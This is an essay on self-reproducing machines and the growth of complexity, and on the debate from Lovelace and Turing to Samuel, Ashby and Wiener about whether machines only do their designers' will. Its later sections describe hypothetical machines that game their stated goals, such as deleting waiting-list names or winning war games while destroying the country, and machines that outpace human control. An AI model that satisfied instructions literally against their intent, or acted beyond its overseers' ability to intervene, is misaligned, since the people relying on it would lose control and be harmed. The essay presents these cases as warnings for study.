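In 1958 Homer Jacobson, an American chemist, used a model railway to demonstrate self-reproduction. Two kinds of car ran around an oval track with several sidings. One kind carried instructions in a mechanism based on punched cards, and the other could detect passing cars and switch the points. Jacobson placed one of each on a siding. As other cars came past, the pair diverted the right ones onto the next siding, in the right order, to form a second pair like the first.

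Jacobson supplied complete cars, track, sidings and power. Every car of the first kind also came with its instructions already in place, so the system didn't need B, the copier in von Neumann's scheme. He described a version that would copy the instructions, but he didn't build it. He acknowledged that his models were simple assemblies of complex parts, the reverse of living things. He thought the environments in von Neumann's models were just as arbitrary as his own.

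Later robots have the same limitation. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University reported a robot made of four cubes, each about ten centimetres wide. Each cube can swivel along a diagonal cut and grip others with electromagnets. The robot picks up new cubes from fixed feeding points and stacks them into a copy of itself in a few minutes. The copy helps in the later stages. The experimenters supplied the cubes with motors, magnets and processors already built in, and restocked the feeding points by hand.

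In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported self-reproduction with living parts. They made small clumps of frog embryo cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clumps pushed some of the cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clumps. A computer search found a C-shaped parent that gathers cells more effectively, though reproduction still stopped after a few generations. Each ready-made part is a living cell, far more complicated than anything the clump does to it. The clump does not pass on a description either, since the loose cells already contain a frog's DNA.

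A robot can also use ready-made parts to grow and repair itself. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described robots made from motorised bars with magnetic ends. The bars can join into larger structures, which can then add more bars to improve how they move. The bars come with their own motors and batteries.

### Closure

In *Scientific American* in 1956, Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would need no ready-made parts. They would take materials from air, water and soil and energy from sunlight, refine the materials, make parts, and assemble them into copies of themselves. People would harvest the surplus. Moore thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or several decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if it didn't.

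He thought von Neumann had solved the logic of the problem and expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part. The plants would have to be small or very thin, because the energy needed to build one grows with its mass, while the sunlight it collects grows only with its surface area. Their population would also have to double faster than money does at compound interest, or there would be no economic reason to build them. *From Idea to Reality* adds that he advised against giving the plants the ability to evolve, in case they developed undesirable traits.

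The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the same goal through ordinary manufacturing. In 1957 he imagined a workshop with enough different machines to make copies of every machine in it, and asked what the simplest such workshop would be. Engineers call a system's ability to make its own parts closure. Closure is complete if the system can make all of its parts, and partial if some must come from outside.

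The best-known attempt to estimate closure for a physical factory is *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study. It presents a design for a factory that would start from a 100-tonne seed on the Moon, mine lunar soil and build further factories. The report estimates that 90 to 96 per cent closure is feasible. The rest would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which would be sent from Earth.

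If a factory can't make the last few per cent of each copy, the imports grow along with the population. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 95 per cent of each copy by mass. The first copy needs only 5 tonnes from Earth. After ten doublings there are 1,023 copies, which together have needed more than 5,000 tonnes.

Those last few per cent are also the hardest to get rid of. Beams make up much of a factory's mass and need little more than metal and a way of shaping it. A computer chip weighs almost nothing, but making one takes extremely pure chemicals, precise optics and very clean rooms. A factory that includes this equipment must also be able to make it, along with whatever is needed to make it. The last 5 per cent of the mass could therefore require more kinds of machinery than the first 95.

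The grid avoids this problem because the rule that governs every cell can turn an empty one into any working part after a few pulses. Simulated constructors therefore have complete closure, and several have copied themselves in full using only empty cells. The blocks, trains and robot cubes have no closure because they assemble parts but don't make them. Moore's plants and the lunar factory would have started from raw materials, but both remained designs.

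## The case that machines can build machines more complicated than themselves

A machine that copies itself exactly only preserves its level of complication. To show that complication can increase, von Neumann relied on the fact that the constructor's tape can also describe another machine, D.

### Adding D and then changing it

Suppose the constructor A+B+C starts with the tape φ(A+B+C+D). Its usual cycle produces (A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D). The new machine contains everything its parent does, plus D. It can also reproduce, because it has a working constructor and a tape that describes all of it. D can be anything that A is able to build, as long as it doesn't interfere with A, B and C. Von Neumann compared D to the by-products that organisms make in addition to reproducing themselves. *From Idea to Reality* uses the name "maker-replicator" for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose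 factory.

Chance can then change D. Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change of one element anywhere in the system. Its effect depends on where it falls:

| Where the change falls | What happens |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C | The machine usually fails to reproduce |
| In D | The machine still reproduces, and its offspring have the original D |
| In the part of the tape that describes A, B or C | The machine produces an altered offspring, which von Neumann expected to be sterile |
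| In the part of the tape that describes D | The offspring has a different machine, D′, and passes it on |

Von Neumann did not list the second case, but it follows from his design, since A builds from the tape and does not use the parent's D. In the last case, the mutation is heritable. B copies the altered description and A builds D′ from it, so the offspring's tape matches its machinery and its descendants will carry D′ too.

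If, for example, 1,000 symbols on the tape describe A+B+C and 100 describe D, then about 9% of random changes (100 in 1,100) fall in the description of D. Most of these will make D worse or useless. But the machine can still reproduce with a useless D′, so later changes can build on it.

Replacing symbols doesn't change the tape's length. If the symbols are binary digits, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible 100-digit descriptions of D. That leaves enormous room for change, but the fixed length limits how large D can get. The description gets longer only if the copier accidentally inserts extra symbols or copies a stretch twice. If B copies the 100 symbols for D twice, the tape then has 1,200 symbols and the offspring has two Ds. One can keep doing the old job while changes accumulate in the other, as can happen after gene duplication in living things.

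The description of the constructor doesn't have to grow with D. If the copier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each symbol wrong, a 1,000-symbol description of the constructor is copied without error about 37% of the time, whether D takes up 100 symbols or 100,000. A lineage can therefore add to D without making its constructor any more likely to fail.

The code also affects how easily a tape can grow. In the grid, where the tape lists cells in order, an extra entry near the beginning would shift the later cells into the wrong places and probably wreck the constructor. In the 1949 code, which lists building steps, an extra step at the end leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

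### A threshold in the millions

Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size below which automata can build only automata less complicated than themselves. Above that size, construction can become "explosive" if it is properly arranged, with each automaton producing others that are more complex and can do more. He guessed that the critical number of parts would be "in the millions" for automata made from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but said he had no good estimate. If Kemeny's estimate of 200,000 cells for the machine in the grid is right, the threshold there is lower than von Neumann's guess, although a cell with 29 states can do more than a girder or a muscle.

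One example is enough to establish the claim about machines above the threshold, and the constructor is one. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann said only that above a certain level the degenerative tendency "ceases to be universal", so some large machines may still be unable to build anything more complicated than themselves. The claim about machines below the threshold is much harder to establish because it covers every possible small machine, and von Neumann offered no proof of it.

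A high threshold also makes it hard to explain how the first self-reproducing machine arose, because natural selection among such machines can't begin until one exists. Von Neumann called the existence of organisms "a miracle of the first magnitude". Self-reproduction makes it less miraculous, because one lucky accident is enough to start a population. But if a machine needs millions of parts before it can build its equal, an accident that put them all in the right places would be very unlikely. Von Neumann's argument explains only how complication could keep rising once such a machine exists.

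### Reproduction that is too easy

The claim about small machines seems to have simple counterexamples. Burks describes a grid whose cells have two states, "zero" and "one", where a cell enters state one whenever any of its neighbours is in state one. If a single cell counts as an automaton, every cell in state one reproduces itself in its neighbours, even though it has one part instead of millions.

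Burks concluded that a self-reproducing automaton must have some minimum complexity for the result to mean anything, so he required that it also be a Turing machine. Von Neumann's machine can meet this requirement because the grid has room for a universal computer alongside the constructor, and the combined machine can copy itself.

The requirement turned out to be too easy to satisfy. In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin describes a counterexample that Gabor Herman published in 1973. Herman designed a grid whose cells are simpler than von Neumann's. Each cell combines the working head of a universal Turing machine with a trivial kind of reproduction, like the growth of a crystal. Herman concluded that the existence of a self-reproducing universal computer and constructor has no bearing on the problem of reproduction in organisms and machines. He also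 concluded that mathematicians needed new conditions to exclude trivial cases.

Universal computation doesn't guarantee non-trivial self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain such replication. Herman had already shown that universal computation can accompany trivial reproduction. Both results make universal computation a poor test of whether reproduction is interesting.

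In 1984 Christopher Langton objected that Burks's requirement was too strict. He proposed that reproduction is non-trivial if a machine copies its description and decodes it in two separate processes, as von Neumann's machine does. His example was a loop of fewer than a hundred cells with a short arm. Signals circulate around the loop and split each time they reach the arm. One copy stays in the loop as the description, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn a corner. After four sides the arm closes on itself and becomes a new loop. McMullin thinks, with some doubt, that this machine is trivial too. The loop's signals can only make an arm longer or bend it, so changing them won't give the offspring a useful new part.

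Von Neumann had suggested a different test, that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo heritable mutations. This would exclude crystals, which reproduce themselves under any naive definition. Burks's cell fails the test because its only other state is blank, so it has no variant to pass on. The Penroses' wooden blocks pass because each kind of pair produces its own kind.

The number of possible variants must also matter. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp use the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's distinction between limited heredity, in which only a small number of variants can reproduce, and unlimited heredity, in which the number is indefinitely large. The blocks have two variants, whereas von Neumann's constructor has one for every D it can carry.

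### McMullin's version of the problem

McMullin argued in 2000 that von Neumann had set out to learn how machines can construct others more complex than themselves "in a general and open-ended way", and that reproduction was part of the answer. McMullin was replying to Burks, Herman and Langton, who had all tried to say what makes self-reproduction non-trivial, which he considered a different problem.

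Rocha also thinks von Neumann was looking for a threshold beyond which machines can reproduce while possibly becoming more complex. The Illinois lecture supports this reading, since von Neumann starts with the two beliefs about complication and uses self-reproduction to decide between them. Burks's reading fits the later manuscript better, because there von Neumann treats self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions and promises a definite answer only to the first.

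McMullin describes what a solution to the problem about complexity would have to include. Take a set of machines, each with its tape, and write X → Y if X can construct Y, either directly or after a random change to X's description. A solution needs the following:

- The machines in the set cover a wide range of complexity.
- The arrows connect the whole set.
- X → X holds for every machine in the set, so that they can all reproduce.

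McMullin adds the last condition "for good measure". Natural selection requires it, but needs other things too.

One constructor is enough to provide such a set. Let S(D) be (A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D). The same A, B and C work whatever D is, so S(D) → S(D) holds for every D that A can build and that doesn't interfere with the constructor. Descriptions can be any length, so there are infinitely many of these machines. If one change to φ(D) gives φ(D′), then S(D) → S(D′). Enough replacements, insertions and deletions will turn the description of any D into that of any other. If none of the intermediate Ds interferes with the constructor, a chain of arrows connects S(D) to every other machine in the set.

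It follows that some machines build others more complicated than themselves. Suppose a path of arrows leads from S(D₁) to S(D₂), and S(D₂) is more complicated than S(D₁). If no machine on the path built anything more complicated than itself, S(D₂) could not be more complicated than S(D₁). Von Neumann did not define complication, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the argument works for any measure that gives each machine a number and ranks the last machine above the first.

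Other designs can also provide such a set. Programs in Tierra, a computer-simulated world, copy themselves directly, without a separate coded description, and McMullin and colleagues count them as having unlimited heredity too.

### Whether the complication was already there

A sceptic can reply that A+B+C builds the larger machine only because somebody first wrote the description of D on its tape. Von Neumann had already conceded this, and he added in 1948 that the instructions are presumably even larger than the product. Although the machine gains D, the machine and its tape taken together seem to gain nothing.

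Algorithmic complexity makes this objection precise. Standish explains in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the algorithmic complexity of a description is the length of the shortest program that generates it on some agreed universal Turing machine. Let K(x) be this length for a description x.

Now let s₀ be the state of von Neumann's whole grid at the start, and sₜ its state after t steps. The grid is deterministic, so anyone can calculate each state from the one before, as Burks points out. We can therefore generate sₜ with a program made of three pieces: the shortest program for s₀, the shortest program for the number t, and a routine that applies the grid's rule t times. (The pieces have to mark their own ends so that the computer can tell them apart.) The shortest program for sₜ is at most as long as this one, so

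K(sₜ) ≤ K(s₀) + K(t) + c

where c is a constant that covers the routine. For example, Codd's machine needs about 1.6 × 10^18 steps to copy itself. We can write that number with 61 binary digits and a few more to mark where it ends. During all those steps, the shortest description of the grid can grow by only about that much plus the constant. A similar limit applies to any single machine in the grid, except that the program must also give the machine's position and size.

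This rules out rapid growth in description length, but not slow growth. Suppose that no program shorter than 100 binary digits generates φ(D). A constructor without this description could still build D by building a machine from each 100-digit description in turn. But there are about 10^30 such descriptions, and trying them all at a billion machines per second would take about 40 trillion years.

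The limit does not apply when changes are random, because the inequality assumes that the starting state determines everything that follows. Specifying which of 1,100 binary digits has flipped takes about 10 digits, so a single random change can add about 10 digits to the shortest description. A deterministic grid would have to run about a thousand times as many steps to raise its limit by the same amount.

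A machine can also gain complexity from its environment. The inequality limits the complexity of the grid as a whole, but not how much of that complexity ends up inside machines. If the surroundings are complicated to begin with, a machine may incorporate some of their structure. The surroundings also affect which lineages survive, so the surviving tapes gradually come to reflect what works there. Von Neumann's grid is deterministic, so anyone who wants mutations has to introduce them.

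The sceptic is therefore right about a D that a designer wrote on the tape, but not about a D′ that arose by chance and that nobody had described.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean what a thing can do, and description length is a poor measure of that. Standish points out that random strings have the highest algorithmic complexity, although people think of them as containing no information. A tape of random digits that describes a useless heap could easily score higher than a tape that describes a calculator. Short programs can also be very capable. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end needs little more than the rules and a search routine, but it would play perfectly if it had enough time. The inequality does not limit how well a machine with a short description can perform.

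Standish prefers a measure that counts only the part of a description that makes a difference. For tapes of a fixed length, it is the number of binary digits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tapes that produce the same behaviour. If 40 of a tape's 100 digits have no effect, 2^40 tapes behave alike, and the tape scores 60. Random tapes score close to zero if we class them together as gibberish. Standish applied this kind of measure to a run of Tierra and found that the programs had grown longer without becoming more complex. Insertion and duplication make room for complication, but they don't produce it by themselves.

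### Changes to the constructor

So far only D has changed. If A, B and C had to stay the same, every machine in the family would have the same constructor and code. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that a change in the description of A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile.

Changes to A are especially risky because A determines what the symbols on the tape mean. The tape describes the offspring in the parent's code, but an offspring with an altered constructor, A′, may read that code differently.

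McMullin and colleagues accept that such offspring are typically sterile, but argue that some may survive. Suppose A contains a table that lists a part for each symbol, and one symbol, q, doesn't occur on the present tape. A mutation changes the table so that q means a muscle instead of a girder. The offspring reads the rest of its tape just as its parent did, so it reproduces normally and passes on the new table. If a later mutation puts q into the description of D, D gets a muscle where it would have got a girder under the old table, so the change to the table has changed which machines a single mutation can produce.

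McMullin and colleagues tested the idea in Tierra with a program that reproduces by decoding a description, using a table that is itself part of the description. Programs with altered tables appeared and passed those tables on to their offspring. When the description from one of these descendants was put into the body of the original ancestor, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant from it, which confirmed that the code had changed. McMullin and colleagues call the result very preliminary, and they didn't expect such simple changes of code to matter much for evolution. The mitochondria in human cells use a slightly different genetic code from the rest of the cell, which is further evidence that codes can change.

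The experiment refutes the claim that such changes always lead to sterility, but von Neumann may not have held that view. McMullin and colleagues say he seems to have discounted viable changes completely. They rely on the 1949 lecture, whose text Burks had to reconstruct. In the later manuscript, von Neumann calls the altered offspring only "presumably sterile".

Building offspring from a description could have an advantage, because the code used to read the description can evolve. When programs copy themselves directly, as they normally do in Tierra, the same programs are always one change away from any given program. McMullin and colleagues suggest that a lineage whose code can change might reach forms that direct copying would not.

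### Existing paths and likely ones

The family of machines S(D) contains paths from simple machines to complicated ones, but evolution need not follow them. McMullin and colleagues point out that if selection favours simple forms over the variants within easy reach of them, long-term growth in complexity stops, even if many complicated forms lie further along those paths.

In the example with 1,000 symbols for the constructor and 100 for D, selection could easily favour machines without D. Suppose a machine's reproduction time is proportional to the length of its tape, so that a machine without D reproduces every 1,000 units of time and a machine with D every 1,100. If each kind starts with one machine and doubles in number each time it reproduces, then after 110,000 units the machines without D have doubled 110 times and those with D 100 times. The machines without D then outnumber the others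 by 2^10, or about a thousand, to one. If parts are scarce, the machines with D may disappear.

D can spread only if it makes up for the delay, for instance by finding parts faster. In this example it would have to speed up reproduction by more than 10%, and each later addition would also have to offset the delay it adds, or add very little. Von Neumann's construction guarantees that such a D can be inherited if it appears. How often one appears depends on the surroundings, and in his grid, where any empty cell can serve as raw material, a machine would gain nothing from being better at finding parts.

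## Whether a machine only carries out its designers' intentions

A random change to φ(D) can give a machine something that nobody wrote on its tape. But most machines run on instructions that people did write. According to an older objection, related to the one from description length, whatever any such machine achieves is really the work of the people who instructed it.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

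In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace published a translation of Luigi Menabrea's account of the engine in 1843 and added long notes. In the last note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought its role was to help people use what they already knew.

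Lovelace warned her readers against exaggerated ideas about the engine, but she thought it could do more than arithmetic. In another note she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could handle. She denied only that the engine would originate the result.

The British physicist Douglas Hartree, an early user of electronic computers, revived her remark in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949). He thought it was true of the machines of his day, but he left open whether someone might one day build a machine that could learn.

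Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made a stronger claim in *Science* in September 1960, replying to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener had argued in the same journal in May, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

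The central passage of Samuel's reply appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote. It has no will, and nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, except when it malfunctions. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Unless a machine malfunctions, everything it does follows from its program and its input.
2. A machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
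3. So any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones, which the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules.
4. An intention derived in this way is still not the machine's own.
5. So the machine has no intentions of its own.

Samuel allowed that a program might change its own rules, or change the way it changes them, and even that one machine might design and build another with greater abilities. He could therefore have accepted everything von Neumann said about complication. But he argued that a machine would do these things only if instructed to, and that however elaborate it became, it would still be carrying out human wishes and would have no will of its own.

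The argument goes from what follows from a program to what somebody intends, but a program can have results that nobody intended. Suppose a programmer writing a payroll program types a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine adds tax to everyone's pay. The machine has not malfunctioned, and the overpayments follow from the program and the data, but she did not intend them. Samuel could fairly defend his conclusion by replying that the machine didn't intend them either, but he would be conceding that a working machine can do something nobody wanted.

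Samuel also needed to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people, whose aims come from genes and teachers they did not choose. He wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that man's will is an illusion, but this gives no reason to reject the second belief.

### Turing's replies

Alan Turing had answered Lovelace ten years earlier. In *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) argues that Turing's writings on machine intelligence grew out of a scientific controversy in which Hartree was one of his main opponents. The best known of these writings, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), introduced what people now call the Turing test.

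Turing agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate anything. But the Analytical Engine was in principle a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital computer capable of originating something. Turing then considered two versions of Lovelace's objection.

One version of this view is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known general principles. Samuel later rejected this comparison between machines and people.

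The other version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he was careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise comes from a creative mental act by the observer and reflects no credit on the machine. He said that recognising something as surprising takes the same mental act whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine.

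Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice and the weather surprise people too. Turing made a better point about why people expect machines never to surprise them. They assume that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, which would mean that working out consequences adds nothing of value.

Even in simple cases, a machine can do more than carry out its designers' intentions. A programmer can write a few lines that find the millionth prime number without knowing what it is. The answer, 15,485,863, follows from her instructions alone, but she learns it from the machine and could not have told the machine to print that number.

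Turing drew the distinction most clearly in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But we need not know in advance what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. This is a proposal about how to use the word "originate", which he did not claim to have proved.

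Turing also thought that people would not have to write all of an intelligent machine's program. Mühlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, describes the estimate that led him to this view. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day, and he guessed that a program that could imitate an adult in conversation would need about 10^9 digits, which would take sixty people fifty years to write. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it.

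The teacher would use signals of reward and punishment, making the machine more likely to repeat what it did shortly before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment. Turing saw that this teaches very slowly, because each signal conveys at most one binary digit. He therefore wanted the child machine to understand some language as well.

Learning seems to conflict with the idea of an automaton, whose rules never change. Turing answered that the fixed rules determine how experience alters other, temporary rules, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. He expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

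When a person teaches a machine, it is debatable how much of the result belongs to the teacher. In a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952, Turing said he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation and had needed to intervene a great deal to get any result. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked who had been learning, Turing or the machine, and Turing supposed that they both had. Turing also had no theory of what a mind needs besides obedience to its teacher. As Mühlenbein notes, he called this "initiative" and defined it only as whatever intelligence requires in addition to discipline.

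Turing compared minds to atomic piles, an analogy close to von Neumann's complication threshold. In a pile below a critical size, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, whereas in a larger pile it grows. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in return. He asked whether a machine could be above it. Like von Neumann, he had no way to measure where the threshold lies.

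### Errors foreseen only in general

Turing's examples show that a designer may not know what her machine will do. In the discussion of von Neumann's 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium, the biologist Paul Weiss assumed that an artificial machine can correct errors only if its designer first knows what kinds to expect. He contrasted this with a nervous system, which keeps working after accidents or experimenters have altered its pathways in ways that nobody could have predicted. He doubted that any mechanism could contain remedies for an endless variety of disturbances.

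Von Neumann began with machines that check each other. Suppose a computer makes one error in 10^10 operations and has to solve a problem that takes 10^12. It will make about 100 errors, so it is useless for this problem. Now suppose three such computers compare results after every operation. If only two agree, all three continue with that value, and if none agree, they stop. The system can then go wrong only if two computers err on the same operation. The chance of this is 3 × 10^-20 per operation and 3 × 10^-8 for the whole problem, or about one in 33 million. The designer doesn't need to know which computer will fail or when.

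Weiss repeated that this works only for known types of error, and von Neumann disagreed. If an engineer designs an electrical machine to work as long as every resistor is within 10 per cent of its design value, the machine will survive any experiment that stays within this limit, however ingenious the experimenter. Armour plate that withstands impacts up to a certain strength will stop any shell within that limit, even one from a gun that nobody had thought of when the plate was made. Von Neumann concluded that designers need to foresee errors only "generically", by "some decisive traits", and not in complete detail.

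This answers Weiss's doubt about what is conceivable, though von Neumann declined to say how evolution had arrived at such safeguards. The protection also covers only faults that fit the general description. If the three computers share a design fault, their results may all be wrong in the same way and still agree.

The exchange bears on Samuel's argument because people can also intend things generically, without foreseeing each case. The designer of the armour meant it to stop every shell up to a certain strength, so she intended it to stop the new one, although she never had that shell in mind. In the same sense, a programmer who tells a chess program to look for checkmate intends whatever checkmate it finds. Samuel's claim about subsidiary intentions is plausible if he meant generic intentions, but not if he meant that programmers have each result in mind.

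However, a general description of what a designer intends usually covers cases that she would have excluded if she had thought of them. For example, a program that has to shorten a hospital's waiting list can do so by deleting names, which fits the instruction but isn't what anyone wanted.

### Selection from random variety

A designer might foresee her machine's play in general terms and still be unable to give it more skill than she has. In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, attacked the old principle that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, points out that the argument from design for the existence of God depends on the same principle.

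Suppose the designer of a chess machine plays badly. If she builds in only her own ideas of good play, the machine will have her weaknesses. But she can add a source of random variation, which will produce ways of playing she would never have thought of. Most of them will be terrible. The machine tries them against opponents and keeps the ones that win. The designer has to recognise checkmate, which a beginner can do, but she doesn't have to know how to bring it about. After enough games, the machine may play better than she does.

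The extra skill comes from the games. The editor's introduction therefore credits the design jointly to the designer and the environment, which gives the machine information about what works. This changes the meaning of Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that nobody put in. He mentions input data as well as the program, and the data need not come from the programmer.

Ashby generalised the idea a few years later in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He argued that solving a problem always means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is easy. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as binary digits, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more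 than a hundred thousand times a second. It also produces an enormous amount of nonsense, so the hard part is selecting the right answer.

Ashby then considered the objection that a designer's machine "can select only what he has made it to select", and so can do no more than its designer. He compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could give out more work than a man puts in. A modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. He does this without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal.

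Selection can also work in two stages, with a small choice bringing about a much larger one. Ashby imagined choosing between the only two plumbers he knew, a selection of one binary digit. His secretary then found the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 binary digits (since 2^15.6 is about 50,000).

Ashby had also built a machine that worked in this way, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. If the needles did not settle in the middle, the machine kept changing the settings inside the boxes until they did. The settings came from a table of random numbers, which provided about 300,000 combinations. Ashby decided what counted as stable, but he did not know which combinations would make the machine stable.

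A critic can still point out that Ashby chose the test. He even said that the designer "has, in a sense, selected" the outcome as the ultimate consequence of her actions, but argued that the machine's selection may be much larger than hers. That is a good answer to the claim that a machine can do no more than its designer, but it doesn't rebut the claim that the machine is working towards her goal, since she decides what counts as success.

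The amplification also takes work. The secretary could find the number quickly because somebody had already compiled the directory. A machine searching for the 73 digits of Ashby's equation by random trials needs about 10^22 attempts if only the whole string can be tested. At a billion attempts per second, that takes about 300,000 years. If each digit could be tested separately, two attempts per digit would be enough on average, or fewer than 150 in all. But whoever built such a test would already have to know the equation. Selection is most useful when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, and when partial success gives some guidance.

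### A program that beat its author

Checkers was such a case for Samuel. Anyone can tell who has won, but nobody at the time could analyse the game completely. He described his checkers program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the year before he answered Wiener.

The program looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that each player would choose his best move. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. The program learned largely by changing the weights.

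Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), illustrates this with three features and two possible sets of weights. The table applies his weights to two invented moves:

| Possible move | Command of the board | Mobility | Pieces | Score with weights 9, 4, 4 | Score with weights 10, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 2 | 65 | 63 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 3 | 68 | 61 |

The program plays Q with the old weights and P with the new ones. Nobody programmed it to choose P. Its author wrote the rule for revising the weights, and the program arrived at the new weights by applying that rule to games.

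Samuel's program revised its weights without a teacher. It scored the current position directly, then again by looking ahead. The second score was usually more reliable because it took account of what could happen next. If the second score was higher, the program increased the weights of the features that had counted in its favour and reduced the weights of those that had counted against it. If the second score was lower, it did the opposite.

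The program could also play against itself. One version, Alpha, revised its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during the game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha kept losing, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights so that it would not stay stuck. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that turned out to be of little use.

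The program also learned by memorizing positions along with the scores it had found by looking ahead. When a later search ended at one of these positions, the stored score already took account of the moves beyond it, so the program could look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Samuel never let the program change the weight it gave to having more pieces than the opponent. Without a fixed weight, the program could have made the direct score and the look-ahead score agree perfectly by giving every position the same value. The fixed weight made the program try to get ahead in pieces.

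Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than he did after eight or ten hours of play. Wiener gave the time as 10 to 20 hours in his *Science* paper. In his book, Wiener wrote that the program beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period, but that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some further instruction and practice. Wiener added that the program was clumsy at finishing a won game because it used the same strategy at every stage.

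Samuel's 1960 claim is consistent with this. He supplied the rules of the game, the aim, the list of features and the method for revising their weights. The final weights followed from these and from the games the program played, so in his terms they expressed subsidiary intentions. He also wanted the program to become better than he was, so it carried out his plan each time it beat him. The program could not have invented a feature missing from his list, which Samuel regarded as a shortcoming.

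A passage printed in Creative Computing (1977) extends this to computers in general. If a computer thinks or learns, it will do so because of its program, but this does not mean that it can be no more intelligent than its programmer.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener used Samuel's program to support the opposite conclusion. In his 1960 paper he wrote that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. He also rejected the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put into it, because people often take this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to them.

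In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener accepted that "in one sense" the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he denied that the designer must have foreseen the machine's new habits, arguing that a designer who had foreseen them would have no trouble defeating his own creation.

This inference is too quick. Samuel could have followed every step of his program on paper and still lost, because he could not have done so in the time he had for a move. A designer's loss to his own machine shows that he cannot keep up with it, which was the basis of Wiener's main warning.

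Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand every machine they make "sooner or later", but the machine may have finished by then. A switch that turns the machine off is useless to someone who does not know when to use it. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are perfect. Wiener compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who fall over because they can no longer sense the position of their muscles, even though the muscles work.

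Wiener also warned that a machine may do what people asked for and not what they wanted. He took his examples from stories about magic. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and cannot remember how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Magic in these stories carries out requests literally, and Wiener expected automation to do the same. A bottle factory set to maximize output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

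Wiener was most concerned about war. A learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to train on war games. If the game's scoring leaves out national survival, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

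The dangers described in these two warnings make each other worse. People usually correct a badly stated wish after seeing its early results. They cannot do this if the process is too fast or its results stay hidden until the end.

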